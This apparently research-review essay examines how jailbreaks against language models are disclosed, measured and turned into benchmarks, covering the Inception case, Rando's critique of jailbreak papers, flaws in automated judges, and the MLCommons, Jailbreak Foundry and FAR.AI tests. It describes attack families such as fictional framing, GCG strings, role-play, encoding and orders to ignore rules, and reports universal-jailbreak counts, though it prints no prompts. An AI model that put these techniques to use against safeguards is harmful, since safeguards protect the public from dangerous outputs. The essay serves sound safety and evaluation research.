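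One objection is that an attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets protected access, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Relying on universities and non-profits would mainly help people with institutional connections, who already have the easiest access. An appeals process would also help independent researchers.

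They also described how fear leads some researchers to share findings only with close contacts, delay publication or study milder attacks. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it shows that this happens but not how often. Patrick Chao, one of the co-authors, also led JailbreakBench, so it is clearly possible to want both an open archive of attacks and better rules for reporting them.

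By 2025 the emphasis had moved from protecting researchers to getting their reports to the right people. Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* describes what people usually do when they find a flaw. They tell nobody because they don't know where to report it, they email one company, or they post on social media before someone else gets the credit. People who found jailbreaks lacked most of the established platforms, legal protections and rewards that exist for ordinary security flaws. Google alone paid $12 million in one year to researchers who found those flaws.

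*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a proposal from 34 authors. A finder would fill in a standard report with the system's name, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the finder would also report how often they appear, because a model may give a dangerous answer only once in fifty attempts. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then send the report to every affected company and relevant government agency, and later to the public.

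The Center would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time, which makes coordinated disclosure more workable for jailbreaks that are hard to fix. But if a weakness has no known fix, a developer could keep asking for extensions. Granting them all would have much the same effect as an NDA, so someone at the Center would have to be willing to refuse.

*FLARE-AI* (June 2026) audits 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and introduces a working open-source one. The audited systems come from AI developers, cybersecurity groups and organisations that collect reports of AI flaws. They were often hard to find and unclear about what they accepted. They asked for different information, sometimes omitting what a recipient would need to judge urgency, and rarely coordinated with one another. They gave no guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse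 images.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a conscientious finder could spend a day or more filling in forms to report one jailbreak to a dozen affected organisations. Their system asks for as few as six pieces of information, or up to 30 if the case needs them, and turns the answers into a single report that software can read. The finder then chooses who receives it.

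Researchers can report an attack privately to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process. The report enters the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws, and its experts review it with the university's AI security team. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that have built products on the model. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same one.

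FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Anthropic and Google were among the developers consulted on the design, which is encouraging but doesn't commit them to act on the reports they receive. The system can save a finder hours of paperwork, but it can't make a developer reply, and CERT/CC's experience with an earlier jailbreak suggests that getting a reply may be the harder part of reporting.

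### The Inception case

In March 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began telling AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuszmar had reported the first, a fictional-scenario attack he named Inception, and Jacob Liddle had reported the second. On April 25, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which listed eight affected services for Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them for serious purposes.

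OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek had 50 days' warning before publication, Meta had 38, and X, then listed as the vendor of Grok, had 17. Of the seven, only DeepSeek had a published reply, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak rather than a deeper flaw in the system. The CERT/CC notice recorded DeepSeek as not affected by Inception but also listed it as affected.

The notice also said that various vendors had replied and changed their services, but it named none of them. Readers could see whom CERT/CC had told and when, but couldn't tell which chatbots were now safe. Coordinated disclosure had warned companies and informed the public, but it had worked less well for establishing that anyone had fixed the problem.

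Kuszmar returned to the subject on July 14, 2026, in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for *IEEE Spectrum*. It described several weaknesses that worked across nearly all major language models and called for slower deployment and more transparency. A new complaint followed in December, in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. The report links to the *Spectrum* article and relays the account of a researcher who worked with CERT staff and is almost certainly Kuszmar.

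According to the researcher, two of seven jailbreaks worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after hearing about them. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. Anthropic didn't answer emails about it and doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the complaint.

If the account is accurate, it is embarrassing for Anthropic, because blocking the exact wording of a known attack is about the easiest patch there is. But the evidence is one person's retest. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in the model it had then and let it return in a later one, or it may have used "resolved" to mean only that the report was closed. It may also have decided that a low-severity jailbreak didn't deserve much effort. Each would be a different kind of failure, and Anthropic could settle the question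 by saying what it changed.

The complaint could become public only because no permanent NDA covered Inception. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty who retested an old jailbreak and found it still working would need the company's permission to tell anyone. The bounty's NDA covers resolved jailbreaks, including those the company has wrongly marked as resolved. Outsiders therefore have little chance of catching the kind of mistake Kuszmar appears to have caught when it involves a biological jailbreak.

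### What other people can test under each rule

Open publication lets anyone add an attack to a test set the same day. Coordinated disclosure delays its addition to public test sets, but other developers can test their own models in the meantime if the finder or a coordinator tells them about it. Later testing depends on what the finder publishes, because a general description is enough to warn people but not to repeat the exact test, which requires the original prompts.

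AI agents can now rebuild an attack from a paper's text, as Fang and colleagues' agents did, so a detailed description of a method can be nearly as useful to testers and attackers as the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule of publishing only in general terms would therefore need a fairly strict definition of "general". A sentence on the type of attack and its effect would be safe in most cases, but a full methods section might not be.

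Under an NDA, the company that receives a jailbreak can add it to its own tests and training data, but academics can't put it in a public benchmark. The public mostly sees totals. For example, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, quotes Anthropic's result of no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. This helps show how hard the safeguards were to break, but outsiders can't use it to check what Anthropic counted as universal or to try the near misses on another model.

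NDAs also affect which attacks reach public test sets. If the most dangerous jailbreaks go to bounty programmes and milder ones go into papers, a model could do well on public tests and still be vulnerable to the most dangerous attacks. The fear of punishment that Longpre and colleagues described would have a similar effect, because it leads researchers to study milder attacks.

A finder can also withhold the details. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, announced a universal jailbreak and said it would stay unpublished. There seems to be no public account since then of how it worked or whether anyone has patched it. Withholding the method kept it from people who would have copied it from a post, but it also left everyone else unable to test the claim. A private report to a coordinator would have kept the method just as secret and let someone confirm that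 it worked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do this for the whole industry. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, warn all affected companies at once and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Participating companies would pay the bounties. It could keep the prompts private and rerun them on every new model to check whether attacks marked as resolved had stayed resolved.

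## The case that jailbreak papers draw effort to the wrong problems

Supporters of open publication and of private reporting disagree about how to release a jailbreak, but both assume that finding it was worthwhile. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, then a researcher at ETH Zurich, questioned whether most academic jailbreak research is worthwhile. He compares it to the yearly competition for the lowest error rate on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. In his view, academics now compete in the same way for slightly higher attack success rates, and learn little about why safeguards fail.

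Rando asks anyone planning a paper whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one. The first jailbreaks revealed a new vulnerability by showing that rewording a request could get past a model's refusals. So did GCG, Zou and colleagues' automated search, which adds a string of nonsense characters to a request. Another fictional scenario or way of encoding a question usually exploits a known weakness. Rando sees just as little value in showing that a small change gets a patched attack working again.

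He notes that researchers still test defences with the original GCG and ignore its slightly better successors. This supports his claim that the successors added little. It also limits the harm they could have done, since an attack nobody uses wastes its developers' time but hardly distorts anyone's tests.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* also compares jailbreaks to buffer overflows, which occur when a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. An overflow can let an attacker take control. Rando writes that after a well-known paper explained how to exploit overflows, researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers with more examples. The important later work introduced new kinds of exploit, such as attacks that reuse code already in memory, or new defences, such as marker values that reveal an overflow.

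The analogy is less convincing because engineers could explain exactly why an overflow happened, but nobody can explain as exactly why a model answers a harmful request in one disguise and refuses it in another. One more example of a known weakness may therefore still help researchers work out how far it extends.

Rando would still welcome papers that break a defence whose makers call it robust, find a new type of vulnerability or study new types of system, such as AI agents. In a later version of the essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, he added three objections from colleagues:

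- Researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. Rando agreed, and suggested that they consult colleagues and outside reviewers while planning a project.
- Even minor papers bring people into the field and build shared knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems where possible.
- Models are getting harder to jailbreak. Rando accepted this, but put most of it down to companies surrounding their models with extra, hidden components. He said that people had still broken every system in some way.

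The objection about newcomers is a good one, because a variation on a known attack is a manageable first project for a doctoral student. Rando's advice suits experienced researchers better.

### The precedent of slightly altered images

Something similar had already happened in research on image recognition. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that changes to a picture's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier mislabel it. Many papers then proposed defences and presented them as security improvements. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and can alter it only within a small numerical limit.

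Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Spammers design their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. An attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, the example researchers often used to justify their work. Later tests also showed that 18 of the proposed defences were weaker than claimed.

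Dozens of research teams once adopted a convenient test and kept using it without checking whether it resembled a real threat. That precedent is worrying even though jailbreak researchers haven't repeated this particular mistake. They let the attacker type anything, and real attackers such as the hacker Trim do use jailbreaks.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that jailbreaks are also harder to study well than altered images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change stays within a set limit and the classifier gives the wrong label, and anyone can check both. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so jailbreak researchers usually ask another language model to decide. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker can type, which makes it hard to compare defences on equal terms. Automated searches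 were good at finding the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but in 2025 skilled people were still better than automated searches at attacking language models.

Using a model as the judge can make a defence look better than it is. In the extreme case, a developer could build the judge into the defence and block every answer the judge flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

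Rando and colleagues want each paper to say whether it aims to expose a real security problem or to advance scientific understanding. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems, such as small changes to images. This recommendation is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of research on such changes. They objected to researchers who claimed, without good evidence, that their work made products more secure, but accepted that there were other reasons to study small changes. An easily scored problem can be a good one to study if researchers are honest about what the score means.

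### How jailbreak papers could bias the field

Together, these criticisms suggest a way for individual papers to affect what the whole field works on:

1. Academics get credit for new attacks with high success rates.
2. They measure success on cheap sets of harmful questions.
3. Developers try to do well on the resulting tests.
4. Threats that are harder to score get less work.

There is good evidence that high success rates make a paper more appealing. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed that most jailbreak papers presented their attacks as highly effective, often with success rates near 100%. Rewarding novelty should discourage the repetitive papers that Rando dislikes, but a new fictional scenario can still look novel to a reviewer who doesn't ask whether the weakness it exploits is new.

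The question sets have clear faults. Of the 520 requests in Zou and colleagues' AdvBench, 24 ask how to make a bomb. Other sets include questions that a model has no reason to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden questions from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found some that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. The comparison had reported its highest success rate, over 80%, on that category and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

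Souly and colleagues assembled a better set of 313 questions that were specific, distinct and refused by the leading models. They also made sure that someone with internet access could write a good answer to each within an hour, so that answers would be easy to grade and safe to publish. Those are sensible reasons, but even this careful test favours questions that are easy to score. It leaves out the requests for which a jailbroken model would be most dangerous, because their answers are hard to find online.

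### How a weak attack gets a high score

Many early papers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. They got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared automatic scores with ratings from five paid people, who rated 1,361 answers from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the paper's own method, StrongREJECT, overrated them by only 0.01. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is.

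One reason for the gap is that a jailbreak can make a model less competent. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this by making models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbreaking them, and checking the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

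The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 40%, the tax is 50%. Attacks that heavily rewrote the question had a tax of up to 92% in maths, while Anthropic's long-prompt attack had very little. Both kinds can get past refusals nearly every time, so a developer couldn't tell from the success rate alone which one to worry about.

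The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first when success was judged by phrase matching, at 96%, and last when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria, at 2.7%. They read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

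A judge can also make a strong attack look weak. In the same study, an attack based on layered fiction had a 0% success rate when scored by a trained classifier and 37% when scored with the StrongREJECT criteria. Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings of the individual answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

Another way to raise a score is to try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

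$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because a published comparison had allowed one method 392 attempts per request and GCG only one. The comparison reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that its own method was more effective.

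Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a Llama 2 model each question 50 times without a jailbreak, using a setting that makes answers more random. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the large comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. A developer who saw only the 88% figure might spend weeks blocking that jailbreak, while people could still get similar results by asking repeatedly.

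Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two equally vulnerable models can make one look safer. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed against each model. On the first, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it correctly labels 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% on both models.

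### Whether better judges solve the problem

One reply is that researchers can use better judges, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) offers some support for it. Mu compared six automatic judges with human ratings on two datasets. The best judge, which divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, agreed with the human ratings 92% of the time on one dataset and 95% on the other, compared with about 90% and 93% for StrongREJECT.

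*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human-checked ratings and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The difference is probably due largely to which answers were rated. The team collected ratings only for answers that another automatic judge had called harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. One of the four judges, the HarmBench classifier, agreed with people 88% of the time on Mu's first dataset, which did include refusals.

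Mu's figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary answers, while the pessimistic figures matter more for attacks that try many times and keep the answer the judge scores highest. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many, even a judge that is seldom wrong will probably mistake a failed attempt for a success, and the researcher will record it as a jailbreak.

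Judges can also mistake harmful answers for harmless ones. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) left harmful answers unchanged and added harmless framing around them. This changed the verdicts of three language-model judges between 57% and 100% of the time. Gao recommends that researchers check the judge in every paper against some human ratings and correct the success rate accordingly. This would take little effort compared with the rest of the work, and it would make many weak attacks harder to publish as strong ones.

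These errors are a good reason to distrust rankings of attacks, but they don't show that models are safe. When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks with their stricter method, most did badly but a few worked very well. An attacker who could choose the best one for each question would have got a nearly perfect score against all three models. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that red-teaming can serve as an existence proof. Finding one working universal jailbreak is enough to show that a model is vulnerable, even without a success rate.

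### What developers and researchers would do otherwise

Inflated scores would do the most damage if developers tried to improve them. Rando and colleagues say developers often respond to a new attack with filters or training aimed at that specific attack. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked against GPT-3.5 but not against the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and suspected that developers had trained the newer models to resist the kind of strings GCG produces. If so, those developers removed a real weakness, but their scores may have improved more than their models' general resistance did.

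However, developers also have private red teams and bounty programmes, which don't have to use public questions or public attacks. A company that learns of a serious weakness this way has little reason to put improving a benchmark score ahead of fixing it. But outsiders can't see how private teams choose their targets, and the people on those teams presumably read the public papers too. How much the papers influence them depends on which published attacks developers include in their tests.

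The claim that other threats get less attention as a result is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody knows what jailbreak researchers would have done instead. Some might have taken up one of the hundreds of open problems in a research agenda Rando recommends on making language models behave as intended. Others might have moved to another topic where results are easy to score, or to making models more capable. Threats that are hard to score would also be hard to write papers about even if nobody studied jailbreaks.

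A conference could provide some evidence by rejecting minor jailbreak papers for a few years. If the authors then moved to neglected problems more often than similar researchers elsewhere, that would support Rando's advice. Without such evidence, we can say that many jailbreak papers have added little, but not that they have prevented more important work.

### Two meanings of "legible"

A threat can be called legible if outsiders can quickly check and score it. Wei Dai, who writes about long-term risks from AI, uses the word differently in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable, and so are unlikely to allow an AI system's release until the problem appears to be solved.

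A problem can be legible in one sense but not the other. Dai's examples of the most legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. Any leader can understand why that matters, but it is hard to score because judging whether the instructions would work takes an expert. Researchers could easily score resistance to tiny changes in images, but few executives would have delayed a product because of it.

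Dai argues that work on legible problems may do no good or even cause harm, at least for people mainly concerned with human extinction and similar catastrophes. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, so companies release more powerful systems sooner and leave less time for the problems that leaders don't recognise. Dai thinks making those problems understandable is more valuable. A follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, includes the question of whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy.

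This complaint differs from Rando's, which concerns papers that teach researchers too little. On Dai's reasoning, even excellent work could be harmful, most clearly a defence that really stopped jailbreaks. A paper that breaks a defence should have the opposite effect. One reader similarly replied to Dai that if attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the results could support a more cautious policy.

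Several other readers doubted that leaders wait for legible problems to be solved. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar doubt by narrowing the argument to problems that are likely to delay a release. The US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 suggests that jailbreaks may sometimes be among them, but that is only one case, and many other models have stayed on sale with known jailbreaks.

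Another reader argued that the best time to work on a problem is often when it has just become legible, because researchers can then test their ideas in experiments. Dai also acknowledges an argument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback. As Dai restates it, solving an obscure problem may first require solving a more obvious one. Jailbreaks could be an example, since Rando himself describes them as a test of how well developers can make a model behave as they want. A developer who can't get a model to refuse weapons requests reliably will probably also struggle to make it follow rules that are much harder to check.

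## How far published attacks decide what is tested

The criticism of jailbreak papers depends on testers using them to decide what to test. Outside testers mostly do this, but developers also have private attacks, so it is harder to tell how much developers rely on published ones.

A jailbreak test uses a set of attacks to disguise harmful requests. The requests determine which harms the test covers, the attacks determine which weaknesses it can find, and many of both come from published work.

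### Shared questions and ready-made attacks

Many researchers take their harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench. HarmBench also includes standard ways of running automated attacks and scoring the answers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) explains that JailbreakBench has ten requests in each of ten categories, which its creators chose with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's policies therefore influenced which harms academics test for in other companies' models as well as its own.

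Popularity has influenced which attacks researchers use. For one comparison, Robey and co-authors used ten of the most popular templates on JailbreakChat, a site where visitors voted for prompts that worked. Hobbyists' votes helped set a standard for measuring new attacks.

Open-source scanners make published attacks easy to run. Two of the best known, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, include published jailbreak techniques as ready-made modules, so a company's security team can try them on its own chatbot without reading the papers. Academic tools such as EasyJailbreak and OpenRT do much the same for researchers. But someone has to turn each new attack into a module first, and most users of these tools will never run an attack that nobody has converted.

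### Rebuilding attacks from papers

Weeks or months usually pass before engineers add a published attack to testing tools. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to shorten this delay, though they don't measure it. One AI agent turns the paper describing an attack into a detailed plan, and another writes the code. A third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper.

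The 30 rebuilt attacks took about half an hour each on average, and 82% of the runs finished within an hour. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it. The average makes the copies look more exact than they were because results that were too high and too low cancelled out.

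The procedure also pushed the average up slightly. When an attack fell more than 10 points short, Fang and colleagues had a second AI system look for mistakes and kept the new version if it did at least as well. They didn't do the same for attacks that scored too high.

The system rebuilt attacks more successfully when it had the original code. The eight attacks it rebuilt from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below their published success rates, while the 22 it rebuilt with code averaged about two points above. In a separate test on five attacks, adding the code raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, and one complicated attack gained almost 49 points. Fang and colleagues chose those five partly because they had shown large gains, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Withholding code can therefore weaken copies of a complicated attack, even if it does little to stop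 people from copying a simple one.

Jailbreak Foundry admits only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The rule is reasonable because a reproduced attack can be checked only against a published result on questions that other people can use. But it excludes attacks tested only on other questions, and attacks posted on forums but never written up as papers. Fang and colleagues also left out attacks that use images or need access to a model's internals. The 30 attacks therefore don't include GCG, an early attack that Rando says researchers still use to test defences.

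The rule could also reinforce itself. If collections accept only attacks tested on AdvBench, researchers who want others to use their attack have a reason to test it there, even though AdvBench's questions are repetitive. Of the 30 attacks, 23 were matched to AdvBench results and seven to JailbreakBench results, but these numbers can't show how many researchers chose a question set so that others would use their attack.

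The choice of attacks greatly affects the result. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same questions and the same judge. The attacks worked on GPT-5.1 29.5% of the time on average. Six never worked on it, including two from 2023, while one from October 2025 worked 94% of the time. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, half the attacks never worked, but one worked 82% of the time. Someone who tested either model with a few well-known attacks could easily have missed the one that worked best.

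### Choosing attacks by mechanism

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tried to make the choice of attacks less arbitrary. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that widely publicised styles such as role-play dominate informal collections of attacks, while less visible kinds get too little attention. A model's score can then improve because the mix of attacks changed, even if the model is no safer.

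Their solution is to classify attacks by how they get past the safeguards. The four broad families are changes to a request's wording, changes to its encoding or format, open attempts to give the model a new role or new rules, and the arrangement of different parts within a prompt. These divide into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. Every attack prompt belongs to exactly one mechanism, so testers can't count it twice and can see which mechanisms they have left out.

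The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, puts this into practice. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, implemented 12 attacks that together cover at least one mechanism in each of the eight categories. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, first in plain form and then disguised by the attacks. The main measure is the resilience gap:

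$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe-answer rate without attacks} - \text{safe-answer rate with attacks}$$

The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the attacks. It rose by an average of about 21 percentage points in the three smaller models, although the team had also used one of them to tune the attacks. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the attacks than without, and the results don't show why. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automatic judge may have misread their answers.

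Choosing attacks by mechanism prevents a popular type, such as role-play, from filling most of the test just because many people post about it. But the test still depends on the public record, because MLCommons takes its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and develops no new ones.

The classification is also limited to published attacks. To build it, Maple and colleagues searched four academic databases, GitHub and online lists for attacks described in English that became public between 2015 and 2025. They gave priority to attacks with a clear threat model, released code or measured success rates. Every mechanism needed at least one documented attack, so they removed branches that had none. A mechanism that attackers used but nobody had written about would have no category, and the benchmark couldn't show that it was missing.

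Publicity can also get an attack considered without going through the literature search. Maple and colleagues accept a prominent attack if reputable media cover it widely, practitioners adopt it quickly, or an outside body wants to include it in a benchmark. They record these attacks separately, which lets others check how much they affect the collection. Accepting prominent attacks this way is a sensible precaution against missing something important, but it favors famous attacks.

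Popular collections may contain so much role-play partly because it works. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, more than any other category they reported. Attacks that put the request inside a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording each did so between 12% and 15% of the time.

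That ranking is tentative. With 12 attacks spread over eight categories, one strong or weak attack can decide a category's score. The team also dropped one attack because the judge couldn't assess it properly, which left one category with no result.

The judge's errors are a more general problem. Of the answers that humans labelled safe, the judge flagged 37.9% as unsafe. It can't have made that mistake as often in the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65% of all answers given under attack. The human-labelled sample must have differed from the benchmark in some important way, so we don't know how large the errors in the category scores are.

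Convenience affected the choice of requests too. Maple and colleagues started with requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. Two reviewers chose the final 24 for each type of harm, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to disguise with different attacks. This preference makes comparisons between attacks fairer, but it leaves out longer, more complicated requests that a real attacker might make.

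MLCommons keeps the 12 attacks secret so that developers can't train their models specifically to pass. Authorised reviewers can inspect them, but everyone else has to take the selection partly on trust. Maple and colleagues say that some of the attacks are several years old, but not which ones or how many.

One advantage of secrecy is that someone who finds an attack could get it into a widely used test without publishing it. MLCommons (2026) invites outsiders to propose new, well-documented techniques for future versions. Community submissions were one source for version 1.0, but outsiders can't tell whether any of its 12 attacks were previously unpublished.

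### Public techniques in new combinations

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, uses published attacks more freely. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities, along with a few of their own. Some carry the harmful request, while others support or disguise it. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

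The testers mostly adapted public techniques instead of copying the prompts, because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of well-known attacks. They reported no results for the original prompts, so their findings can't show how common such patches are. Most of the ideas in the tests came from published work, but many of the prompts were new.

Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

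| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Someone who already had FAR.AI's tools could find a jailbreak by random search for an estimated $58 in Grok 4.5 and $278 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer could run the same kind of search cheaply before release. Public techniques were enough to find serious problems in these two models.

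The expert's combinations were much more successful than the random ones, but Timm and colleagues conclude that both exploited the same weaknesses. Across the two vulnerable models and five areas of harm, random and expert combinations tended to succeed against the same models and in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is about what we'd expect, since both searches drew on the same library of 67 techniques, and skill in combining them can't reveal a kind of attack that the library doesn't contain.

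The MLCommons benchmark would miss some of these combinations. Its classification excludes prompts that mix several techniques when none clearly dominates, because they wouldn't fit into one category. Maple and colleagues plan to deal with them in a later version. The rule makes results easier to interpret, but FAR.AI's success with combinations suggests the rule may leave out some of the most effective attacks.

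Cost also affects what outsiders test. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that repeatedly adapt to the target model, because running them on every request would have been too expensive. MLCommons excludes attacks that take several conversational turns, and only five of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry use more than one. Public tests therefore favour attacks that are cheap to repeat, as well as attacks that are already known.

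### How late an attack reaches a public test

An attack can stay private for months before these collections can use it. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, received a report of one jailbreak on July 15, 2025 and published its entry on April 6, 2026. The table compares those dates with the development of the MLCommons benchmark.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
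| July 15, 2025 | A finder reports the jailbreak to 0DIN | 0 |
| December 31, 2025 | The period covered by the MLCommons literature search ends | 169 |
| April 6, 2026 | 0DIN publishes its entry | 265 |
| October 2026 | MLCommons releases version 1.0 | At least 443 |

An attack's eligibility for the literature search depended on when it first became public. Unless someone else published this technique earlier, it missed the deadline by 96 days. Version 1.0 uses the February 2026 classification unchanged, so the technique couldn't have led to a new category. It could still have entered the benchmark as an example of a mechanism already in the classification, but this can't be checked because the attack set is secret.

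The 265-day figure comes from one entry and can't be assumed to be typical. When CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of the Inception jailbreak, it gave most of the companies 50 days. The two cases involved different organisations and perhaps very different problems, so their average would mean little.

A useful sample would include every jailbreak reported to a bounty programme over a set period, including those still private, with the dates of the report, any fix and any publication. Counting only published reports makes the delay seem shorter than it is, because the slowest cases haven't been published yet. Bounty programmes have these dates and could release them without revealing how the attacks work.

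The delay continues after an attack is published. Jailbreak Foundry is designed to add attacks quickly, but its newest attack comes from a December 2025 paper, more than six months before the current version of Fang and colleagues' own paper, dated July 2026. Of the system's 30 attacks, 18 date from 2025 and the other 12 from 2023 or 2024, which is fairly recent for a public collection.

Rebuilding an attack in half an hour therefore has a limited effect on testing. It removes the engineering work after publication, but it doesn't make bounty programmes publish sooner or benchmarks release new versions earlier. Private sharing could help more. If 0DIN or a similar programme shared its reports with test makers in confidence, the test makers could use an attack months before it became public.

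### What developers test in private

Developers can test for attacks that haven't been published, because they receive private reports and employ people to find new ones. The tests described in their safety reports vary widely in how much they draw on published attacks.

| Test | Where the attacks come from | Could it include an unpublished attack? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | StrongReject, an academic benchmark | No |
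| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (2026) | An automated search for universal jailbreaks | Yes |
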